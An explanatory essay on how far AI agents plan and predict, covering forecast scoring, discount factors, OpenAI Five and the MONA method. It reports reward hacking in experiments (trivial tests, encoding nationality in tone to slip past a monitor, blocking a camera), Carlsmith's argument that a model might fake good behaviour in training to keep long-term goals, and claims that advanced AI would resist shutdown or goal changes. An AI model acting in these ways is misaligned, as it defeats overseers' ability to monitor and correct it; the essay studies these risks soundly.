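# How far ahead AI systems can plan and predict

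## What a time horizon is and how forecasts are scored

A time horizon is the period of future time that a decision or forecast takes into account. Economists and engineers have long used the term, and AI researchers now apply it to agents, programs that choose actions to pursue an objective. How far ahead agents can plan or predict affects what work people can delegate to them and whether they might eventually plan better than the people who supervise them.

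Most agents of current interest contain a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. A language model is a learned model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Its training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and it has no information about later events unless someone supplies it, for instance through a search engine. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training procedure makes actions that brought more reward more likely. An episode is one complete run at a task, over which the procedure adds up the agent's reward.

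### Four quantities with one name

Suppose an agent runs a shop for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and pays suppliers, and the owner looks at the profit at the end. The agent's "time horizon" could mean any of four things.

A time horizon can refer to how much an agent values future rewards compared with immediate ones, such as a pound earned next December compared with a pound earned today. Researchers usually express this as a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step it lies in the future. An agent with γ equal to 1 values future rewards as much as immediate ones, while only the immediate reward counts if γ is 0.

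"Time horizon" could mean the planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent considers consequences when it chooses an action. An agent that places orders may value results in December as much as immediate ones, yet work out each order's effects only three weeks ahead, because the calculation grows too large beyond that or because its designer set that limit.

A system's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It has more to do with sustaining work than with foresight. If a bookkeeper needs four hours to do a shop's accounts, and an AI agent gets them right half the time but fails at most longer jobs, the agent's task horizon is about four hours. These are hours of human labour, not calendar time. The agent might finish the accounts in five minutes, and a year of running the shop might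 consist only of short jobs.

A time horizon can also mean how far ahead the agent predicts accurately. The time between a forecast and when its outcome becomes known is the lead time. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an analysis of records from two forecasting websites, calls this the range and uses "horizon" for the range at which a set of forecasts does no better than chance. For the shop, that horizon might be some weeks out, when the agent's sales forecasts become no better than guesses.

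An agent can be strong on one of these counts and weak on another, so a report that a system's time horizon has doubled means little unless the reader knows which quantity doubled. A perfectly patient agent with a poor model of demand might fill its warehouse with garden furniture in March for a summer boom that never comes. Its patience makes the loss larger because it is willing to give up money now for later returns. Another agent might put the right probability on its main supplier going bankrupt in autumn but do nothing about it, because its objective counts only today's takings. An agent with a task horizon of many hours might complete a full stocktake without losing its place, yet have no useful forecast of next month's sales.

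### The Brier score and the Brier Index

Predictive reach is hard to measure because a forecast is usually a probability. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 and it does not happen, that alone does not show whether the forecast was bad. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and average the results. For yes-or-no questions, the standard measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that puts questions about the future to people and language models, uses 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast.

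Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If an event has true probability p, the expected score of a forecast f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The second term, p(1 − p), is irreducible error, which no model could remove with the information available. It is largest, at 0.25, for a coin toss. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper because it gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same credit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against using it as a main measure.

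Scoring scales differ between studies. Some tournaments add up the squared errors over all the answer options, so scores run from 0 to 2. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a version of this scale, and a forecaster who gives yes and no equal probability scores 0.5 on it. Halving such a score for a yes-or-no question makes it comparable with the scores here.

Brier scores are also hard to interpret because they are based on squared errors. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose converting them to a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Perfect foresight gives 100%, a constant forecast of 0.5 gives 50%, and complete certainty in the wrong answer every time gives 0%. At the time, superforecasters (people with a record of being among the most accurate in forecasting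 tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, which converts to 70.6%. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side every time, but has a Brier Index of only 51%.

Unlike the Brier score, the index can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Kučinskas and his co-authors at first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question the index depends only on the absolute error, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by answering 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to their real belief. The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. They calculated that with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast was already very close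 to 70%. Ranking forecasters by the index gives the same order as ranking them by their average Brier score.

### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a probability of about 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

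Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be less useful than one with worse calibration. The forecaster must give each of 100 cardinals a probability of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 wins, but knows nothing about the candidates. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecast is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win rather than the predicted 10%, but it is plainly more useful.

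The Brier score ranks the two correctly because of how it combines three terms. It equals calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The first two terms are calculated by grouping forecasts by the probability given. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, here 1%. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, and forecasters can't affect it.

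| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster can separate Yes from No well (good discrimination) and still be overconfident (bad calibration). This matters when a decision weighs a probability against costs, because the probability itself has to be right. The shop's agent might rank its suppliers correctly by risk, yet give a 1% chance of failure to each supplier in a group where one in ten fails. An owner who trusts that figure will go without insurance worth buying.

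Brier scores are easiest to split into components such as calibration when the same kind of event recurs, such as whether it rains each day. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) warn that the usual decompositions do not readily apply to forecasts on mixed topics with varying lead times. Tests of language models on world events mostly involve such mixed forecasts, so their calibration figures call for some caution.

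Skill is accuracy beyond that of a simple reference forecast. A common formula is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's, which gives 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a forecaster who only matches the reference. The result depends heavily on the reference chosen. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used a constant forecast of 0.5. In its October 2025 results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, capturing 68% of the possible improvement over that reference, while the best language model captured 60%. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the human forecasts date from 2024.

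But a constant forecast of 0.5 can be very easy to beat. Suppose a type of event happens 5% of the time. Someone who always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475 on average, and so achieves 81% of the possible improvement over 0.5 without knowing anything about the individual cases. Measured against the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past, the same person has no skill.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

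One way to measure how accuracy changes with lead time is to compare the average Brier score of week-ahead forecasts with that of year-ahead forecasts. This works only if the two sets of questions are equally hard.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with an imaginary benchmark of fifty questions with a base rate of 50% and fifty with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but only matches the base rate on the 50% questions, for an average score of 0.125. A second forecaster only matches the base rate on the 5% questions but lowers its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is lower, at about 0.1, so it ranks higher. Suppose the 50% questions are the shop's week-ahead questions (will sales beat last week's?) and the 5% questions are its year-ahead ones (will the street flood?). The second forecaster scores 0.15 on next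 week's sales, where it has real skill, and 0.0475 on floods a year away, where it only predicts the base rate. Comparing those two averages would wrongly suggest that it predicts the distant future better than the near one.

niplav collected about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus, two websites used mostly by hobbyists, with lead times from a day to ten years. Across all forecasts, lead time had almost no correlation with the Brier score (−0.02 on PredictionBook and 0.02 on Metaculus). Among forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites. Questions with distant outcomes were probably often easier, which hid the loss of accuracy at longer lead times, though niplav thinks this explains only part of the pattern. niplav's estimate of the horizon from the pooled PredictionBook forecasts also depended heavily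 on the type of curve used, with one type giving 18 years and another 75 days.

Forecasters who choose their own questions add to the problem. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster who has an average Brier score of p(1 − p) and wants to keep it low should decline every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For a forecaster with an average of 0.16, this means skipping everything between 20% and 80%. If forecasters skip more of these questions at long lead times than at short ones, their long-range average will look better for that reason alone.

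The most direct remedy is to ask the same question and vary only the date. Karger and colleagues do this for questions they generate from data series, such as monthly counts of protests in a country. Forecasters give a probability for each question at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and at one, three, five and ten years. Questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, get a single forecast each. Even with identical wording, the base rate can change with the date. Under steady inflation, it may be uncertain whether prices will be higher in a month, but it is nearly certain that they will be higher in ten years. Predictability also depends on the quantity being forecast. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated world, technologies were more predictable than the state of a treasury or the number of cities. It is safer to measure skill at each lead time against the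 base rate for that question and lead time, and then compare the results.

When forecasters have answered different questions, benchmarks try to correct for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines the adjusted score as the raw Brier score minus the question's estimated difficulty plus the average difficulty of the pool. If the average is 0.15, a raw score of 0.20 on a question of difficulty 0.24 becomes 0.11, while a raw score of 0.06 on a question of difficulty 0.03 becomes 0.18, so the forecast with the worse raw score has the better adjusted score. Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench takes the difficulty of a market question from the Brier score of the market price, and that of a data-series question from a regression that separates the effect of the question from the effect of the forecaster. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical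 Events* instead standardises scores within each question and day, which compares forecasters only with others who faced the same question at the same lead time.

These corrections can also mislead. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, recomputes ForecastBench's scores and tracks those of the superforecasters, who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions from that round with a final answer, their raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. Their lead of 0.0173 did not change, yet their published Brier Index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, because the average difficulty of the pool, which the formula adds back, had risen by 37%. Dominus also estimates that when the market's Brier score rises from one question to another, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds as much, so subtracting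 the market's full score gives forecasters too much credit on hard questions. This made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result, but if distant questions are harder for the market than near ones, the same correction will make long-range forecasts look better than they are.

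## How training sets an agent's planning horizon

In reinforcement learning, the people who train an agent largely decide how far ahead it considers consequences when it acts. They do this through the discount factor, the length of the episodes and the way they assign rewards. Forecast scores measure how well an agent predicts, not how far ahead it considers consequences.

### The discounted sum of rewards

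A reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its rewards. If it receives r₀ now, r₁ one step later and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it is one step away, 0.35 at ten steps and less than 0.0001 at a hundred.

Researchers summarise the discount factor γ in two ways. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of all the weights, which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9. The half-life, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the number of steps after which a reward's weight halves, about 6.6 for the same γ. Rewards beyond both points still count. When γ is close to 1, those beyond the effective horizon carry about 37% of the total weight.

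Both figures are in steps, so the time they cover depends on how often the agent acts. A γ of 0.998 gives a half-life of 346 steps, which is nearly a year for a shop's agent that makes one decision a day and less than a minute for an agent that plays a fast video game.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players fight for about 45 minutes. Between 2018 and 2019 OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it, and in April 2019 the system beat the world champions. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the system acts on every fourth frame (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). That makes 7.5 decisions a second and about 20,000 in a game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

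During one training run, OpenAI (2018) gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes. In the paper that introduced the training algorithm, the longest half-life was half a second. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports an even higher γ, 1 − 1/6300. The last row of the table gives the γ needed for a half-life of one year at the same rate of decisions.

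| γ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in game time | Effective horizon in game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| 0.999841 | 4,366 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.99999999707 | 237 million | 1 year | 1.4 years |

Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected long horizons to need new methods, such as splitting a task into subgoals. OpenAI concluded that existing algorithms could work if run at a large enough scale. To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took an agent they had trained with an effective horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more games against the original agent, up to the longest horizon tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains tapered off. Because the experiment started from an agent that already played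 well, it doesn't show that an untrained agent could learn with such a long horizon.

A γ with eight nines is easy to set but hard to learn with, partly because returns become noisy. If the reward at each step includes independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the return has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − γ²). That is about 41σ at γ = 0.9997 and about 13,000σ with a one-year half-life. The effect of a single good decision stays the same size, so the agent needs about 100,000 times as many tries to detect it as it would at γ = 0.9997.

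An agent trained on year-long episodes would get far fewer tries than one trained on short games. In 2018, OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota against itself every day, which is enough for about two million 45-minute games but only 180 year-long episodes. After each year-long episode, the training procedure would have to work out which of 237 million decisions contributed to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

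Long episodes also delay learning. A training game could take two hours to run, and in an early version of the system, Berner and colleagues waited for each game to finish before training the agent on it. By then the agent had been updated thousands of times, and training on its old behaviour was often useless or harmful. They switched to sending data during the game, in pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

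OpenAI also rewarded OpenAI Five for things like kills and gold, in addition to winning, so some of the reward came sooner after the decisions that earned it. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses in an earlier one-against-one version of the game, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, below the best agent trained with the extra rewards. Intermediate rewards shorten the time over which the agent has to assign credit, but they depend on the designers knowing which early results lead to later success.

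### Value estimates

An agent can learn about a 45-minute game from 34-second pieces because it also learns a value estimate, V(s), of the return it will collect from state s onwards. If an action brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, then V(s) should on average equal r + γV(s′). After every step, training adjusts the estimate to bring it closer to this equality. At first, only states just before a win get a high value. Then the states that lead to them do too, and so on back towards the start of the game.

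OpenAI Five trained on 256-step segments of play. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9997, about 93% of the weight in the return lies beyond the end of a segment, so the agent could learn about those later rewards only through its value estimate, V. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* reports that the training procedure traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, yet the system learned to play hour-long games.

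Value estimates also help agents that search, meaning that they work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. An agent that searches three steps ahead can score each plan as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

Suppose the shop's agent searches three weeks ahead and is deciding in August whether to order winter coats. The coats cost money immediately, and nobody buys one before October. If the agent counted only the profit or loss over the next three weeks, it would never place the order. But if it has learned from earlier years that a full stockroom in September leads to good winter sales, V gives that state a high value and the order looks worthwhile.

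This extra reach is more useful the more accurate V is. V is a long-range forecast that the agent learned from past experience, and when γ is near 1, almost all of any error in V carries over into the decision. For example, if a competitor opens next door, the agent may keep valuing a full stockroom as it did before.

OpenAI Five did no search. Its network chose actions directly from what it observed, and any foresight it had came from training. Researchers have to infer such an agent's planning horizon from its training set-up and how it plays, because the agent performs no lookahead calculation that they could observe.

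### When a shorter horizon plans better

People usually shorten an agent's planning horizon to save computing time, and accept worse plans in return. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a shorter horizon can also give better plans when the agent has learned its model of the world from limited data.

An agent's planning discount factor can differ from its evaluation discount factor. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and is used to measure how well the agent does, while the agent uses the planning discount factor to choose its actions. Suppose the agent estimates from data how often each action in each state leads to each other state, then finds the policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) that would be best if those estimates were right. It should plan with the evaluation discount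 factor if its model is perfect, but with an estimated model it often does better using a lower one.

The reason resembles overfitting, which happens when a statistical model is so flexible that it fits the noise in its data. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point in a small sample and still predict new points badly. Jiang and colleagues proved that a longer planning horizon adds the same kind of flexibility. They held the rewards fixed and counted the policies that could be optimal for at least one way the environment might respond to actions. When γ is 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it reaches at least A^(S−2), where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.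 The more policies that could be optimal, the more likely it is that errors in the model will make one of them look best.

They also derived an upper limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(γₑ − γ)R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

Here γₑ is the evaluation discount factor, γ the planning discount factor, R the largest possible reward, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which vanishes as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulates. The limit is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ, which rises with more data.

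Experiments by Jiang and colleagues supported this. They generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions each, and set the evaluation discount factor to 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. In practice nobody knows the best value in advance, so the researchers tried a usual remedy for overfitting. They split the data, built a model from one part and tested each value on the rest. This method came close to matching the best fixed value at every sample size.

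The pattern also appeared in a larger problem where the agent had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times per decision. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated sequences, the agent earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and that depth grew with the number of sequences.

Random worlds of ten states are much simpler than running a shop, and they may make short horizons look better than they are. An agent that looks three steps ahead would miss important rewards that come only after long preparation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a follow-up that assumes an accurate model, finds that the possible loss from a short horizon depends on features of the rewards and of the transitions between states. The result also fits with OpenAI Five, which gained from longer horizons in a game where it could play 180 years'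 worth of matches a day. An agent with six weeks of sales records has much less data, and if it plans by feeding a learned simulator's predictions back into the simulator, the errors also compound.

### What sets the horizon of a language model

A language model doesn't make a fixed number of decisions per second. When developers train one by reinforcement learning, a step may be a single reply or a command to another program, and a user might take a minute or a week to answer. The discount factor therefore doesn't translate into calendar time as it does in Dota. The planning horizon that training encourages depends more on how long an episode lasts, when the reward arrives and who judges the work.

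Episode length matters because training can't respond to consequences that come after the last reward. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, gives the example of a training run lasting from January to July. That run can't penalise the model for ignoring what happens more than six months after it acts. Usually the limit is much shorter, such as the end of one conversation or one programming task.

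Within an episode, how far ahead a model learns to plan depends on when rewards arrive and which steps they affect. If a model gets a single reward at the end and training credits all the earlier steps with it, the model learns to take early actions that increase that final reward. If training instead rewards each step separately and ignores later rewards when crediting it, the model has no such incentive, even in a long episode.

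Whoever judges a model's decisions during training can reward them for their expected long-term effects. For example, a company could reward a model today for decisions that its managers expect to raise profits in five years. Carlsmith notes that such a model might learn to pursue long-term profit, or only to do what impresses the managers. Which it learns depends on how good the managers' judgement is.

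### MONA

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose combining a short training horizon with a far-sighted judge. They aim to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. They are most concerned about multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one and a supervisor who checks each step sees nothing wrong.

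Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. MONA drops the later rewards by setting the discount factor γ to 0. It replaces them with an approval reward, which is a supervisor's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the supervisor can see why those actions would help.

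The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded when its code passed, and also when a second language model judged the tests correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the starting point somewhat artificial.

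In another setting, a language model decided on made-up loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow pointed to the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the finances of an English applicant, whom it was supposed to reject, more doubtfully than the identical finances of a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

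Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards in these experiments. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step affected how the model learned to do the first. This is clean evidence that the training horizon caused the hacking, but the episodes had only two steps, so the experiments compared a horizon of two steps with a horizon of one.

Researchers tested longer horizons in a simple grid world. An agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both boxes. In training, the agent counted rewards for a set number of steps and ignored everything later except the approval. As the researchers lengthened this horizon, the agent became more likely to cheat. As they added random errors to the approval, it needed a longer horizon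 to do the task at all. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizons.

The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval for the first step. The hidden signals returned because the fixed copy responded to the tone of the summaries. The training horizon was still one step, but the approval now depended on the episode's outcome.

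MONA can reduce an agent's performance when the supervisor wouldn't recognise a good strategy. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts, who later judged it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, since a human supervisor would not have approved it. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, when developers could still detect and correct reward hacking, and intended it for much more capable systems.

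### Goals that reach beyond the training episode

A short training horizon removes the reward for planning further ahead, but the resulting system may still have long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same reward, so training does not directly favour either.

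It isn't always obvious where training treats an episode as ending. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), which Carlsmith discusses, an agent can each day take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers treat each day as a separate episode, so an agent trained only on its own day's reward should take the 1. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, did take it. But with certain settings, agents trained with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, gave the reward away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm didn't count rewards from future days. A method that repeatedly keeps the best performers from a population of agents also favoured giving the reward away. Developers therefore need to check that their training procedure treats what they call an episode as one.

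One argument for expecting long-term goals even from training on short tasks is that goals don't normally come with a time limit. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may learn the goal of solving them, which doesn't expire when the five minutes are up. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler to represent, which could make training more likely to produce it. Human evolution is a loose precedent. It has never selected for effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people try to influence the future on that scale.

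Carlsmith also points out that a model's planning horizon may not be set in calendar time. In training, the model might learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain amount of text, and the same limit could cover months once it works with people who take days to reply. A model could also start with a mix of habits and impulses and settle on a goal with no time limit only later, when it reflects on what it is trying to do. He is wary of relying on this possibility, because many people never reflect this way and many who do still choose short-term goals.

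The main argument against expecting training to produce long-term goals is that it penalises them whenever they reduce reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, it gets no reward, and training makes that behaviour less likely. Even a long-term goal that never causes such an obvious failure may lead the model to waste effort on things that earn no reward. Developers can also test for long-term goals by offering the coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it not to accept.

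How well this works depends partly on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how much training allows behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. A long-term goal that wastes a little effort could survive if there is a lot of slack, but if there is little, training would remove the goal unless it never reduced the reward.

Whether training can remove a long-term goal also depends on when the goal forms. The coin test assumes that the model doesn't understand its situation. A model that knows it is in training, and that training will change it if it accepts the later coins, has a reason to refuse them because it wants more of them in the long run. It would then behave like a model with a ten-minute goal. The case that training can remove long-term goals is therefore much stronger for goals that form before a model understands its training than for goals that form afterwards.

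Training might even give a model a long-term goal because that goal motivates pretence. If a model's short-term goal fits poorly and it would earn more reward by pretending, a long-term goal that led it to pretend would raise its reward. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen easily. Training changes a model through many tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward, and making a model slightly more patient may not do so. He compares it to slightly altering the connections in the brain of someone who mainly wants to spend time with their family, in order to make them devoted to the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, since models have so many adjustable parameters that small improvements may add up to unexpected changes. These arguments are theoretical, and Carlsmith would prefer to settle the matter by experiment.

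Carlsmith thinks that longer training episodes, and training a model specifically to complete long tasks, make goals beyond the episode more likely. Longer episodes also weaken the protection that a limit on the episode provides. A model that cares about nothing after the episode can still hide its intentions or seek power during it, and *Scheming AIs* notes that in a long episode this could look much like the long-term plotting that the limit was meant to rule out.

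## Time preferences of people and of language models

Training may give an agent goals that extend beyond the episode, but how much the agent would give up now for a later reward is a separate question. Economists have studied this trade-off in people for decades, usually by asking them to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

### Why people prefer rewards sooner

People may want money now because they might die before a later payment arrives, because the payer might default, or because they need it this month. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of three decades of research, distinguishes such reasons from time preference, which is caring less about a benefit because it comes later. Experiments often can't separate the two. Someone who takes £100 today over £110 next year may be impatient, short of cash or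 doubtful about being paid. The discount rates that researchers infer from people's choices vary enormously between studies.

The standard model, which the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937, discounts at a constant rate:

V = r / (1 + ρ)^t

Here V is the present value of a reward r that arrives after a delay t, and ρ is the discount rate. The formula is equivalent to discounting in reinforcement learning with a discount factor of γ = 1/(1 + ρ).

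People often depart from this exponential model. They discount steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones, and a hyperbola usually fits their choices better:

V = r / (1 + kt)

A higher k means steeper discounting. A reward loses value at a rate of k per day at first, and at k/(1 + kt) per day once the delay reaches t days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people whose k was about 0.013 per day. For those people, a reward loses about 1.3% of its value per day at first, but only about 0.2% per day at a delay of one year.

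Hyperbolic discounting can make people reverse their preferences. Suppose a shop owner can have £100 on some date or £130 thirty days later. The table shows the present value of each payment for an exponential discounter, for whom money loses 1% of its value with each day of delay, and for a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.013.

| Days until the £100 | £100, exponential | £130, exponential | £100, hyperbolic | £130, hyperbolic |
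|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100.00 | £96.16 | £100.00 | £93.53 |
| 30 | £73.97 | £71.13 | £71.94 | £73.03 |
| 365 | £2.55 | £2.45 | £17.41 | £21.19 |

The exponential discounter always prefers the £100, because delaying both payments equally reduces their values by the same proportion. The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the £130 while the £100 is more than 23 days away, but switches to the £100 once it is closer. Samuelson's model rules out such reversals, though people don't necessarily see their departures from it as mistakes they want to correct.

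### What could limit an artificial agent's horizon

A program doesn't age, and it has no rent to pay this month unless its designers give it an objective that depends on such things. But the shop's owner might still shut the agent down or replace it with a newer version. If the agent is a language model, its conversation will eventually end, and the next one will start with no memory of it unless the system saves notes.

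Whether being replaced shortens an agent's horizon depends on its goal. If an agent running a shop wants the shop to make as much profit as possible over twenty years, being replaced by an equally capable agent with the same goal gives it no reason to value later profit less. If it counts only the profit it earns itself and will be replaced in March, it places no value on profit after March, much as a person who cares only about their own consumption places no value on what happens after their death. The end of a conversation limits what the agent can do more than what it values, and leaving notes for the next conversation can remove some of that limit.

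For an agent that values only what it collects itself, a risk of shutdown works like a discount rate. If it has a 99.9% chance of surviving each day, a reward in t days is worth 0.999^t times as much as the same reward now, which is exponential discounting. If it doesn't know the risk, its discounting can be hyperbolic. Let h be the daily risk, and suppose the agent's beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Its average chance of surviving t days is then

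∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic formula, but an agent that reasons this way doesn't reverse its preferences, because surviving is evidence that the risk of shutdown is low. If k is 0.013, a year without a shutdown lowers its estimate of the daily risk from 1.3% to about 0.2%, so when the £100 is due it still prefers to wait for the £130. A hyperbolic curve fitted to one set of answers therefore can't show whether an agent is impatient or just unsure that it will be there to collect.

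An agent that cares about later outcomes also has a reason to survive until then. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and keep their goals from being changed, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) argues that even an agent that places no value on its own survival may try to survive as a means to its goals. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, intelligence alone wouldn't make an agent patient, and a very capable agent could care about the next million years or only the next ten minutes.

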